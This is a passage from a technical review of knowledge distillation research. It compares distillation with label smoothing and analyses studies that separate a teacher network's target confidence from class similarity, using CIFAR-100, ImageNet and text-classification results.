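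Yuan and colleagues explained both experiments by comparing the loss functions of distillation and label smoothing. At T = 1, distillation trains the student on the mixed target (1 − α)y + αq, where y is the hard label and q is the teacher's output. Label smoothing uses the same target but replaces q with equal probabilities for all classes. If a teacher gave each of 100 classes a probability of 1% on every image, distillation would be identical to label smoothing. Yuan and colleagues therefore described distillation as learned label smoothing, and label smoothing as distillation from a virtual teacher with chance-level accuracy.

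Label smoothing and distillation can still produce very different targets. With 100 classes and λ = 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct class 0.901 and every other class 0.001, whatever the image. Distillation with equal weights on the label and the teacher's output gives the correct class 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.99 for an image where the teacher's confidence in that class is 0.98, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80 for an image where it is 0.60. If the second image is a maple and the teacher gives oak 0.30, the target for oak is 0.15, which is 150 times its target under label smoothing.

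The equivalence also holds only at temperature T = 1. At any other temperature, the hard-label term still uses the student's probabilities at T = 1 while the teacher term uses them at T, so the two terms no longer combine into one loss with a mixed target.

Yuan and colleagues argued that a higher temperature makes distillation more like label smoothing, because the teacher's softened output gets closer to uniform. They did not account for the student's own temperature in this argument. A student that matches an almost uniform target at T = 20 can still be very confident at T = 1, whereas label smoothing pulls the student's output at T = 1 towards uniform. Nearly all their experiments with weak teachers used T = 20, so the formal equivalence with label smoothing does not explain those results. They did note that a high temperature keeps their hand-made teacher's loss from being equivalent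 to label smoothing, and the same argument applies to ordinary distillation.

### A hand-made teacher

The hand-made teacher is a formula that gives the correct class a probability a and splits the rest equally:

probability of the correct class = a, probability of each other class = (1 − a) / (N − 1)

Yuan and colleagues set a to 0.99 and used temperatures of 20 or 40. This teacher is always right, and its targets contain no information about class similarity or which images are difficult. With 100 classes, each incorrect class gets a probability of about 0.0001, and the correct class's logit is 9.2 higher than the others. At T = 20, the difference shrinks to 0.46 and the target confidence to 1.6%. A student that matches this softened target has a confidence of 0.99 at T = 1, so the teacher term discourages confidence above 0.99 equally for every image.

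They compared this teacher with label smoothing, with a copy of the student trained on hard labels, and with a more accurate network. On CIFAR-100 the more accurate teachers were an 18-layer ResNet for the two compact networks, a 50-layer ResNet for the 18-layer one, and the ResNeXt for GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. On ImageNet they tested a more accurate teacher only for the 18-layer ResNet. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

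| Dataset | Student | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Hand-made teacher | Copy as teacher | More accurate teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 69.32 | 70.88 | 70.96 | 71.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 70.83 | 72.09 | 72.23 | 72.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 18 layers | 75.87 | 77.26 | 77.36 | 77.10 | 77.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | GoogLeNet | 78.15 | 79.07 | 79.22 | – | 78.84 |
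| ImageNet | ResNet, 18 layers | 69.84 | 70.02 | 70.24 | 70.42 | 70.40 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 50 layers | 75.77 | 76.38 | 76.42 | 76.41 | – |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 121 layers | 75.28 | 75.24 | 75.62 | 75.72 | – |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt, 101 layers | 79.28 | 79.67 | 79.76 | 79.56 | – |

On CIFAR-100, the hand-made teacher raised accuracy by 1.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the more accurate networks and 0.9 for label smoothing. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average gains were 0.6 points for the hand-made teacher, 0.8 for the more accurate teacher and 0.4 for label smoothing, and the more accurate teacher was ahead for all four students.

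The hand-made teacher is much better evidence for regularisation than the one-epoch teacher. Its formula contains no information about maples and oaks, yet MobileNetV2 got most of its gain from it. It even did slightly better than the one-epoch ResNet, whose usefulness may therefore not have depended on class similarity.

The hand-made teacher also beat label smoothing in all twelve comparisons, including those on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither method contains information about class similarity, so the difference must come from how they restrain confidence or from tuning. The hand-made teacher has more settings to tune, and on CIFAR-100 Yuan and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.95 for the two compact students and 0.10 for the other two.

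### Small gaps between methods

Most of the gaps between the hand-made and real teachers are too small to rank the methods. MobileNetV2's accuracy differed by 0.40 points between the one-epoch and fully trained ResNet teachers, and its standard deviation with the one-epoch teacher was 0.35 over three runs. Two of the paper's tables also give different accuracies for GoogLeNet. With hard labels, it is 78.15% in one and 78.72% in the other. With the ResNeXt teacher, it is 78.84% in the first, while the second implies 80.11%. The paper also reports the gain from 78.15% to 78.84% as 0.99 points, although the difference is 0.69.

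Yuan and colleagues used 70-epoch runs to search for the temperature and weight for each pair of networks. In their code's documentation, *Implementation for our paper*, they advise against using other versions of the PyTorch software library because slight differences could change the best settings. Gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points between methods are therefore not reliable.

The hand-made teacher matched some real teachers but not the best ones. Yuan and colleagues' reversed-role experiment also included ordinary distillation for comparison. With the ResNeXt as teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 71.65% and the 18-layer ResNet reached 77.84%, which are 0.77 and 0.48 points above their results with the hand-made teacher. ShuffleNetV2 reached 72.32% with a DenseNet as teacher, 0.23 points above its result with the hand-made one. This pattern fits Shen and colleagues' conclusion that more accurate teachers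 produce better students.

The experiments support the claim that distillation can help without class similarity. They don't show that regularisation is equally or more important, because the gains from the two sources may overlap. If a student gains 2.50 points from the hand-made teacher and 2.67 from a real one, the 2.67 points don't necessarily divide into 2.50 from regularisation and 0.17 from class similarity. Part of the real teacher's benefit may come from class similarity reducing overfitting in its own way.

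### Zhang and Sabuncu: confidence that varies between images

Label smoothing and the hand-made teacher give every image the same target confidence. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, argued that the target should vary between images. A typical picture of a maple should get a higher target confidence than one that could also be an oak, and a teacher's outputs reflect this difference.

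They gave a statistical reason for it. Suppose that each image has its own true class probabilities and that its label is a single draw from them. One draw is little evidence, so a statistician would combine it with a prior, which acts like β additional imaginary labels. If r gives the shares of these labels that belong to each class, the best estimate is

(y + β r) / (1 + β)

If r gives every class an equal share, the target is that of label smoothing with λ = β / (1 + β), so λ = 0.1 corresponds to one ninth of an imaginary label. If r is the teacher's output, the target is that of distillation at T = 1, and with equal weights the teacher counts as much as the real label. The prior is therefore the same for every image in label smoothing but depends on the image in distillation.

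To measure the variation, Zhang and Sabuncu looked at the probability c that the teacher gives to the correct class of each training image. They defined confidence diversity as the differential entropy of c:

h = −∫ f(c) log f(c) dc

where f is the density of c over the training images. The value is low if the teacher is about equally confident on all images and high if its confidence is spread out. A teacher with a confidence of 0.80 on every image has the same average as one with 0.99 on half of the images and 0.61 on the others, but in the first case the confidence says nothing about which images are difficult.

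Zhang and Sabuncu's first evidence was a correlation. Over ten generations of self-distillation with a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, confidence diversity grew and test accuracy generally rose. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper objected that the last generation seemed no more accurate than the first network, and that accuracy did not follow diversity. Zhang and Sabuncu also varied the temperature of a single teacher. Diversity stopped growing at about T = 2.5, and the student's accuracy levelled off near the same point, while the average entropy of the targets kept rising. But a higher temperature also makes class similarity more visible to the student, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of diversity.

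### The same average confidence with and without variation

Zhang and Sabuncu's main experiment is a better test. They compared label smoothing with self-distillation at the same average target confidence, 0.85. The distillation target weighted the hard label 0.6 and the teacher's prediction 0.4, and they chose the temperature so that the teacher's softened confidence averaged about 0.625. They softened only the teacher's logits and left the student at T = 1, so the hard-label and teacher terms merge into one target at any temperature.

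They ran this comparison five times with a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. Self-distillation was more accurate than label smoothing in every case, and the general pattern held at average target confidences of about 0.9 and 0.7. Müller and colleagues had also matched average target confidence and found that distillation from a teacher trained on hard labels beat label smoothing. Both results count against the idea that distillation helps only by lowering confidence overall. However, a teacher's targets also contain class similarity, which could explain its advantage.

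Zhang and Sabuncu designed Beta smoothing to remove the class similarity. For each batch of training images, it draws one random number between 0 and 1 per image from a Beta distribution. It then ranks the images by the confidence of a slowly updated average of the network being trained, and assigns the numbers in the same order, so the image with the highest confidence gets the largest number. Each number replaces the teacher's probability for the correct class, and the incorrect classes share the rest equally.

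If the numbers for a batch of four images are 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, the target confidences are 0.98, 0.92, 0.82 and 0.68. They average 0.85, as in label smoothing, but difficult images get softer targets.

Beta smoothing was more accurate than label smoothing in every comparison except the ResNet on CIFAR-100. When Zhang and Sabuncu assigned the random numbers without ranking the images, the results were generally much worse. Variation in target confidence therefore helps a student only if it follows the difficulty of the images.

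Like the results of Tang and colleagues, this suggests that a teacher helps by setting a suitable target confidence for each image. That doesn't account for the whole benefit of distillation, because Beta smoothing matched self-distillation on the bird photographs but was less accurate elsewhere. Zhang and Sabuncu attributed most of the remaining gap to a trained teacher's better estimates of difficulty, but said class similarity might explain part of it. Another NeurIPS reviewer considered the gap a weakness in their argument.

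An experiment with exchanged teachers leaves the same question open. With average target confidence and its variation held fixed, both the ResNet and DenseNet students did better with a DenseNet teacher than with a ResNet teacher. The DenseNet teacher may have ranked the images more accurately or supplied more useful class similarity. In either case, the least probable classes seem to matter little. When Zhang and Sabuncu set the lower half of the teacher's probabilities to zero, accuracy stayed about the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and rose slightly on the bird photographs.

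They also checked whether self-distillation behaves like other regularisers, which help less when there is less overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the student's relative gain over its teacher shrank as the training set grew. On CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay reduced the gain from distillation and improved the networks trained on hard labels. This fits the mathematical results showing that self-distillation partly substitutes for a well-chosen penalty.

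### Calibration and the student's temperature

Zhang and Sabuncu also measured calibration. Label smoothing, Beta smoothing and self-distillation all gave a lower ECE than training on hard labels. Self-distillation was generally much better calibrated than label smoothing, and Beta smoothing did at least as well as self-distillation in most cases.

However, this improvement depended on softening only the teacher's logits. When they divided the student's logits by the same temperature, as in the 2015 method, the student's ECE was almost identical to the teacher's. This is expected, since a student that reproduces its teacher's logits is equally overconfident.

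When only the teacher's outputs are softened, the student itself learns to be less confident. Its ECE was usually well below the teacher's. In one series of runs, however, ECE was relatively large at temperatures above 3, probably because the targets had made the student underconfident. The most accurate setting was therefore not always the best calibrated.

### Sultan: students that become more confident

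Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, disputed the equivalence. Label smoothing always makes a network less confident than training on hard labels would, because it pulls every output towards equal probabilities. In distillation, the student is pulled towards its teacher, which may be more or less confident than the student would have been on its own.

He tested this on four tasks in text classification with two language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. The tasks were to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a sentence answers a question, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. Only the last task has three classes; the others have two. All the runs in the table used T = 1. The figures are the average entropy of the outputs on test data, so lower values mean higher confidence:

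| Student | Training | Paraphrase | Question | Review | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Hard labels | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.110 | 0.270 |
| DistilBERT | Label smoothing | 0.690 | 0.675 | 0.445 | 0.810 |
| DistilBERT | BERT as teacher | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.059 | 0.189 |
| DistilBERT | DistilBERT as teacher | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.276 |
| BERT | Hard labels | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.012 | 0.185 |
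| BERT | Label smoothing | 0.516 | 0.653 | 0.438 | 0.477 |
| BERT | DistilBERT as teacher | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.204 |

Label smoothing raised the entropy in all eight cases. Distillation from BERT lowered DistilBERT's entropy on all four tasks, and self-distillation lowered it on three. BERT became less confident on three tasks when its teacher was the usually less confident DistilBERT, but the drop was much smaller than with label smoothing. Sultan concluded that a student acquires its teacher's confidence along with its knowledge. He found the same general pattern when he also tuned the temperature, up to T = 64.

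The size of the difference is partly due to the settings. Sultan chose the amount of smoothing, λ, by accuracy on held-out data, which led to λ = 0.9 for DistilBERT on the paraphrase task. With two classes, this gives a target confidence of only 0.55, and the resulting entropy of 0.690 is almost the maximum of 0.693. A typical λ of 0.1 would still have raised the entropy, but far less.

Sultan's results are compatible with the formula for mixed targets. At T = 1, a distillation target always gives the correct class a probability below 1, so it is softer than a hard label. But in these experiments, DistilBERT trained on hard labels for only two to four epochs and stopped well short of full confidence. The distilled versions mostly trained for longer, which probably raised their confidence further. Longer training cannot be the only reason for their higher confidence, because Sultan's training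 curves show that the distilled students already had lower entropy early on. In the image experiments, networks train for 150 or 200 epochs, so hard labels have much more time to produce overconfidence.

Distillation also improved DistilBERT's accuracy on every task, by 0.5 to 1.0 points with BERT as its teacher and by 0.5 to 1.3 points with another DistilBERT. Label smoothing helped only with the film reviews. Sultan used a single random seed, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the overall pattern is hard to explain with the simplest form of either explanation. Tasks with two classes have only one incorrect class, so the teacher's output cannot contain any class similarity. The students also became more confident overall, so a drop in confidence cannot explain their improvement. With two classes, the teacher can still supply a different target confidence for each example, including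 a low one where the given label may be wrong.

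## Tang and colleagues, 2020: class similarity separated from confidence

Ordinary distillation passes on both target confidence and class similarity. Tang and colleagues separated the two by building artificial teachers that each kept only one. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with only confidence produced three quarters of the gain from ordinary distillation, and a teacher with only class similarity produced about half.

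In *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022) divided the loss instead of the teacher's output. They concluded that class similarity is the main reason distillation works, and found that the confidence part of the loss could do harm on its own. They disagree with Tang and colleagues less than it appears, because the two methods remove different things.

### Smoothing, class similarity and weighting

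Tang and colleagues attributed the benefit of distillation to three effects. The first is smoothing, where a soft target leaves some probability for the incorrect classes, as label smoothing does. The second is class similarity, which makes the student treat some incorrect classes as closer to the image than others. The third is weighting, where the teacher's confidence in the correct class changes how strongly each image affects training.

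Tang and colleagues expected smoothing to improve the student's calibration, by analogy with label smoothing, but did not measure calibration. A later review, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), lists better calibration among the effects of distillation, along with weighting and class similarity. Zhang and Sabuncu's measurements support this mainly for students whose own logits stay at T = 1 during training.

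### Super-classes in the teacher's outputs

To check that a teacher's outputs contain class similarity, Tang and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and collected its probabilities for 10,000 images. For every pair of classes, they computed the Pearson correlation, which is near 1 if the two probabilities rise and fall together across images and near 0 if they are unrelated. They mapped these correlations with the classes arranged by super-class. The map showed no pattern at T = 3, but at T = 10 it showed a block of high correlation for each super-class.

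A simplified example shows why the temperature matters so much. Suppose the teacher gives every image a logit of 20 for the correct class, 8 for one similar class and 0 for the other 98. If maple and oak are a similar pair, a maple picture at T = 3 gets a probability of 0.87 for maple and 0.016 for oak. The correlation between the two classes' probabilities over all images is only 0.02, because each probability is large on images of its own class and tiny on all others. At T = 10, the maple picture gets 0.069 for maple, 0.021 for oak and 0.009 for each unrelated class, and the correlation rises to 0.36. The teacher still gives oak a higher probability than the unrelated classes at T = 3, but the difference is too small to affect the correlation much.

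The blocks remained when Tang and colleagues kept only the ten largest probabilities for each image. They also appeared in the weights of the teacher's last layer, where classes from the same super-class had similar templates.

Some teachers have less information about class similarity to pass on. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *HACD*, looked at the five incorrect classes that a teacher ranked highest for each CIFAR-100 training image. With a convolutional teacher, 30% of these classes were in the same super-class as the correct class. With Transformer and MLP teachers, only 14% to 16% were, compared with about 4% for classes chosen at random. Tang and colleagues used only ResNets in their image experiments, so their results may overstate what a student can learn about class similarity from a Transformer.

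### More probable classes lie nearer

Tang and colleagues proved that the distillation loss, at its minimum, transfers the teacher's ranking of the incorrect classes to the geometry of the student's last layer. Let x be the vector that enters this layer for one image, and w_k the template of class k. For any two incorrect classes i and j,

|x − w_i|² < |x − w_j|² exactly when q_i > q_j

where q_i is the teacher's probability for class i. If the teacher considers oak more likely than lorry for a maple picture, the picture ends up nearer to the student's oak template than to its lorry template.

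The proof starts from the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum. With p for the student's probabilities and a subscript T for softened ones, this means for every incorrect class k

(1 − α) p_k + (α / T) p_k,T = (α / T) q_k,T

(This formula omits the factor T², which would change only the constants.) For a given image, both terms on the left grow with the student's logit for class k, so the class with the larger teacher probability must also have the larger logit. A larger logit means a smaller distance to the template if all templates have about the same length. With label smoothing, the right-hand side is the same for all incorrect classes, which gives the equal distances that Müller and colleagues observed.

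The proposition describes a student that can bring the gradient to zero on every image. A small student usually cannot, so the result shows the arrangement that training pushes it towards, which it may not reach. The result also doesn't show that this arrangement improves accuracy.

### How confidence weights an image

The weighting effect follows from comparing two gradients for the correct class's logit. Let p now be the student's confidence in the correct class and q the teacher's. With a hard label the gradient is p − 1. With distillation it is (1 − α)(p − 1) + (α / T)(p_T − q_T). Dividing the second by the first gives the weight that distillation in effect puts on the image:

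ω = (1 − α) + (α / T) × (q_T − p_T) / (1 − p)

At T = 1 with equal loss weights, α is 0.5. Suppose the student's confidence is 0.60 on two images. If the teacher's confidence on the first is 0.90, that image has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.875. If the teacher's confidence on the second is 0.60, the fraction is zero and the weight is 0.50. The image on which the teacher is more confident therefore influences the student more.

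The gradients of all classes add up to zero, so the same factor applies to the sum of the incorrect classes' gradients. A two-class task has only one incorrect class, so distillation only reweights the hard-label loss. This reweighting is one way Sultan's two-class students could have gained from their teachers.

In real training, the student's confidence varies from image to image. Tang and colleagues assumed that, at any moment, the teacher's confidence exceeds the student's by a similar margin on all images, apart from random noise. Easier images then again count for more. With a margin of 0.10, an image with confidences of 0.90 for the teacher and 0.80 for the student has a weight of 0.75, and one with 0.60 and 0.50 has a weight of 0.60.

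The assumption fails once the student overtakes the teacher. These are the weights at T = 1 and α = 0.5:

| Student's confidence | Weight if the teacher's is 0.90 | Weight if the teacher's is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 0.97 | −0.67 | −5.7 |

When the weight is negative, training on the image lowers the student's confidence. The weight reaches zero at a confidence of 1 − α(1 − q), the same limit that follows from the gradients of the 2015 loss. The gradients can therefore be stronger on easy examples and still limit the student's confidence on them. While the student is still learning an easy image, the gradient that raises its confidence is larger than for a difficult image. The gradient shrinks as confidence grows, and it reverses at 0.95 for the easy image and at 0.80 for the difficult one.

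Tang and colleagues described the effect as magnifying the gradients of easy examples. At T = 1 this is true only relative to difficult examples, because the formula for the weight simplifies to 1 − α(1 − q) / (1 − p), which is never above 1. At this temperature, distillation shrinks the gradients of all examples, but shrinks those of easy ones least. At higher temperatures, weights can exceed 1 if the loss includes the factor T².

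The formula also corrects the born-again weighting conjecture, which used the teacher's highest probability instead of its probability for the correct class. When the teacher is confident in a wrong class, the image has a large weight under the conjecture but a small one in actual distillation. Tang and colleagues plotted 10,000 CIFAR-100 images at the end of a 20-layer student's training and found a clear positive relation between an image's weight and the teacher's confidence in the correct class.

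### Teachers with only one kind of information

The confidence-only teacher keeps the real teacher's probability for the correct class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. If the real teacher gives a CIFAR-100 picture of a maple a probability of 0.80 for maple, the confidence-only teacher assigns about 0.002 to each of the 99 other classes, whether they resemble maple, like oak, or not, like lorry.

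For the similarity-only teacher, Tang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the correct class's template in the real teacher's last layer and every other class's template. They raised the results to a power below 1 to make small differences more visible, then applied a softmax. Every maple picture therefore gets the same target, which gives oak more probability than lorry. The target contains no information about which maple pictures are difficult, or which look like an oak and which like a willow.

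The similarity-only teacher still limits confidence. With the CIFAR-100 settings and cosines between 0 and 1, its target gives the correct class a probability of at most 22%, before the hard label is mixed in with a weight of 0.7. Both artificial teachers therefore include the smoothing effect, so the fairest baseline for them is label smoothing rather than hard labels.

Tang and colleagues first used synthetic data in which they could set the similarity between classes. They created 50 classes in 10 super-classes, each class with its own direction in a space of 500 dimensions. A number τ gives the cosine similarity between the first direction in each super-class and the others, so at τ = 0 the classes are unrelated. The student was a network with 64 hidden units and the teacher had 128. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

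| Training | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 54.82 | 60.60 | 61.53 |
| Student, hard labels | 38.45 | 42.81 | 47.10 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 55.97 | 56.95 | 57.70 |
| Student, confidence only | 57.05 | 56.99 | 56.25 |
| Student, similarity only | 51.90 | 53.69 | 57.20 |

With unrelated classes, confidence alone beat ordinary distillation. At τ = 0.4, the similarity-only teacher did better than the other artificial teacher. Tang and colleagues concluded that class similarity helps more when classes resemble each other. Consistent with this, similarity alone produced 77% of the gain from distillation at τ = 0 and 95% at τ = 0.4.

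The 77% is more surprising, because at τ = 0 there was no similarity to learn. The similarity-only target was probably close to an ordinary smoothed label in that case, yet it raised accuracy by more than 13 points, so most of the benefit on this task seems to have come from smoothing.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet taught a 20-layer one. On ImageNet the teacher had 152 layers and the student 50. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent over four runs, with standard deviations:

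| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.68 ± 0.42 | 77.98 ± 0.12 |
| Student, hard labels | 72.51 ± 0.27 | 76.34 ± 0.11 |
| Student, label smoothing | 73.87 ± 0.16 | 76.83 ± 0.07 |
| Student, similarity only | 74.30 ± 0.17 | 76.95 ± 0.07 |
| Student, confidence only | 75.08 ± 0.16 | 77.00 ± 0.08 |
| Student, average of both targets | 75.24 ± 0.17 | 77.17 ± 0.08 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 75.94 ± 0.26 | 77.49 ± 0.07 |
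| Student, top classes only | 76.17 ± 0.25 | 77.85 ± 0.03 |

Label smoothing alone accounts for about 40% of the gain from distillation on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, confidence that varies between images adds another 1.2 points, several times the standard deviation, and class similarity adds 0.4. On ImageNet, varying confidence adds 0.17 points and class similarity adds 0.12, which are too close to rank.

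A student trained on the average of the two artificial targets remained 0.7 points behind ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 points behind on ImageNet. This may be partly because averaging halves the differences in confidence between images. The artificial targets also lack the real teacher's information about individual images, such as which maples look like oaks. Tang and colleagues named this as a limitation of the similarity-only teacher.

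Tang and colleagues also tried a similarity teacher that required no trained network. It assigned a probability of 0.60 to the correct class, 0.025 to each of the four others in its super-class and about 0.003 to each of the remaining 95. Its student reached 74.14% accuracy, nearly as high as with the learned similarities. But combining these fixed probabilities with the teacher's confidence gave 75.07%, no better than confidence alone. Knowing which classes are generally alike therefore adds little here once the student has a suitable target confidence for each image. If class similarity explains the rest of the gain, the relevant similarity probably varies from image to image.

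The top-classes variant keeps the teacher's k largest probabilities and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Tang and colleagues reasoned that the smallest probabilities are mostly noise, and that a high temperature makes them large enough to matter. On CIFAR-100, the improvement over ordinary distillation is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet it is much larger than that variation, but the variant also used a different loss weight and a temperature of 3 instead of 20. For a language model predicting the next word, keeping the top 100 of 10,000 words lowered the student's test perplexity from 61.33 to 60.85 (lower is better). Without a teacher, the perplexity was 61.55.

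The best k was 25 of 100 classes on CIFAR-100 and 500 of 1,000 on ImageNet. Tang and colleagues concluded that only a few incorrect classes matter, but the ImageNet result does not fit this conclusion well. They chose the best settings for each method separately and reported each network's best accuracy, so small differences in the table may partly reflect tuning.

### The split by Zhao and colleagues

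Zhao and colleagues left the teacher's output unchanged and split the teacher term of the loss into a correct-class part and an incorrect-class part. They wrote this term as a KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy. The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so the KL divergence and the cross-entropy give the student the same gradients.

Let q_c and p_c be the teacher's and the student's confidence in the correct class. Each incorrect class i has a share of the remaining probability, q̂_i = q_i / (1 − q_c) for the teacher and p̂_i = p_i / (1 − p_c) for the student. If a maple picture gets 0.80 for maple, 0.12 for oak and 0.05 for willow, the shares of oak and willow are 0.60 and 0.25. For every incorrect class,

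log(q_i / p_i) = log[(1 − q_c) / (1 − p_c)] + log(q̂_i / p̂_i)

The first logarithm on the right is the same for all incorrect classes, so one can collect it in a single term. The divergence becomes

KL = D_correct + (1 − q_c) × D_incorrect

D_correct = q_c log(q_c / p_c) + (1 − q_c) log[(1 − q_c) / (1 − p_c)]

D_incorrect = Σ_i q̂_i log(q̂_i / p̂_i)

D_correct compares only the two networks' confidence, and D_incorrect compares only how they divide the remaining probability among the other classes. Because of the factor 1 − q_c, class similarity counts least on the images where the teacher is most confident. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured a median top probability of 0.994 for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, so at T = 1 the factor is about 0.006 for a typical image. A higher temperature makes it larger.

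Zhao and colleagues tested each part alone on CIFAR-100, at T = 4, together with the hard labels. They gave every part a weight of 1, so the incorrect-class part on its own no longer had the factor 1 − q_c. In the names of the networks, "32×4" means 32 layers with four times the usual number of filters, and "40-2" is a Wide-ResNet with 40 layers and twice the usual number. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

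| Teacher | Student | Hard labels | Ordinary distillation | Correct-class part | Incorrect-class part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 32×4 | ResNet 8×4 | 72.50 | 73.63 | 68.63 | 74.26 |
| ResNet 32×4 | ShuffleNetV1 | 70.50 | 74.29 | 70.52 | 74.91 |
| Wide-ResNet 40-2 | Wide-ResNet 16-2 | 73.26 | 74.96 | 70.96 | 74.76 |
| Wide-ResNet 40-2 | ShuffleNetV1 | 70.50 | 74.92 | 70.62 | 75.12 |

The incorrect-class part alone did about as well as ordinary distillation or better. This is strong evidence for class similarity, because the incorrect-class part has no gradient for the correct class's logit. Only the hard label acted on the student's confidence, pushing it towards 1, yet these students gained 1.5 to 4.6 points. Together with the results from Yuan and colleagues' hand-made teacher, which contained no class similarity, this suggests that class similarity and limits on confidence can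 each raise accuracy without the other.

Zhao and colleagues replaced 1 − q_c with a constant to remove the link between confidence and class similarity. For the first pair in the table, a constant of 1 raised accuracy from 73.63% to 74.79%, and a constant of 8 raised it to 76.32%. Across eleven pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, this decoupled distillation beat published results for ordinary distillation by 1.0 to 3.0 points. The best constant was larger for more confident teachers, as expected if it compensates for a small 1 − q_c.

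The factor may also explain why larger teachers don't always produce better students. With ordinary distillation, a Wide-ResNet 16-2 student reached 75.79% accuracy with a teacher at 77.51%, but 75.04% with a teacher at 78.60%. With decoupled distillation, the student did better with the more accurate teacher, reaching 76.45% rather than 76.00%. Zhao and colleagues argued that larger teachers are more confident and so suppress the class similarity in the loss. Tang and colleagues had suggested that a large teacher might be almost equally confident on all images, which would make the weighting useless. The teacher's overconfidence is the cause in both explanations, and these accuracies are not enough to choose between them.

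Zhao and colleagues also tested whether easy examples contain useful class similarity. They ranked the training images by the teacher's confidence and applied the incorrect-class part to only half of them. The student reached 74.23% with the more confident half, 73.96% with the less confident half and 74.26% with all images. They concluded that the teacher's knowledge is richer on images it predicts well. The 0.27-point difference between the halves, reported without a spread, is weak support for that conclusion. But the result shows that the student can learn class similarity from easy examples, where the ordinary loss gives class similarity the least weight.

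### Why the two verdicts differ

Confidence alone gained 2.6 points in Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, whereas the correct-class part alone gained nothing or lost up to 3.9 points. The temperatures, 5 and 4, were too similar to explain this. A more important difference is that the confidence-only teacher's target also divides the remaining probability equally among the incorrect classes. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this adds an incorrect-class part that pulls the student towards equal shares, which the correct-class part alone does not constrain.

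Zheng and Cheng (2025) derive a formula in *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* which implies that, at T = 1, the gradient of the correct-class part is the hard-label gradient multiplied by (q_c − p_c) / (1 − p_c), for every class. This factor is the teacher's contribution to Tang and colleagues' weight. If the student gives a maple picture 0.97 for maple and 0.02 for oak, and the teacher's confidence is 0.90, the factor is −2.3. The correct-class part then lowers the maple logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so oak, the most likely mistake, gets two thirds of the increase. The confidence-only teacher also restrains confidence, but its target for oak is 0.001, so oak's logit falls while the logits of the many less likely classes rise.

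Zhao and colleagues gave a similar reason for the losses. They argued that at a high temperature the correct-class part strongly raises the incorrect logits, and that without the other part the student has no information about which of them to raise. In their test with the Wide-ResNets, accuracy was 73.24% at T = 1, almost the same as the 73.26% with hard labels alone, and fell to 73.05%, 71.69% and 70.96% at T = 2, 3 and 4. When a teacher's confidence on the training images is near 1, the factor above is also near 1, and the correct-class part nearly duplicates the hard-label loss.

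The two studies also treat class similarity differently. Tang and colleagues used one fixed pattern for each class, while Zhao and colleagues used the teacher's output for each image and gave it more weight than ordinary distillation does. The incorrect-class part in Zhao and colleagues' method therefore carried more information and had more influence.

Zhao and colleagues' own results leave a considerable role for confidence, because the correct-class part did help when combined with the incorrect-class part, particularly on harder data. When they trained teachers and students with AutoAugment, which strongly distorts the training images, adding the correct-class part raised accuracy by 1.5 points for one student and 0.9 for another. With wrong labels on 10%, 20% and 30% of the training images, adding it changed accuracy by −0.03, +0.48 and +0.64 points. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by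 0.32 points. They explained that confidence conveys to the student how difficult an image is, which matters little on a training set that the teacher has fitted almost perfectly. Even on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, removing the correct-class part from the best decoupled loss lowered accuracy from 76.32% to 75.30%.

### Revisions of the split

Most recent work still splits the classes into two groups but changes which classes go in each. Zheng and Cheng put the teacher's five most probable classes in one group and the rest in the other. Their loss compares the total probability of each group, then how that probability is divided within the group. They designed it for teachers that give several classes substantial probability on the same image, as their AutoAugment-trained teachers did on CIFAR-100. Averaged over five runs, their students were 0.2 to 1.1 points more accurate than students trained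 with Zhao and colleagues' loss. On ImageNet the improvements were 0.6 and 1.2 points.

*Triage knowledge distillation for speaker verification* (2026) splits speakers into three groups when recognising people by voice: the correct speaker, those likely to be mistaken for the correct one, and everyone else. It shrinks the second group during training. *DeepKD* (2025) instead divides the gradient into parts for the hard label, the correct class and the incorrect classes.

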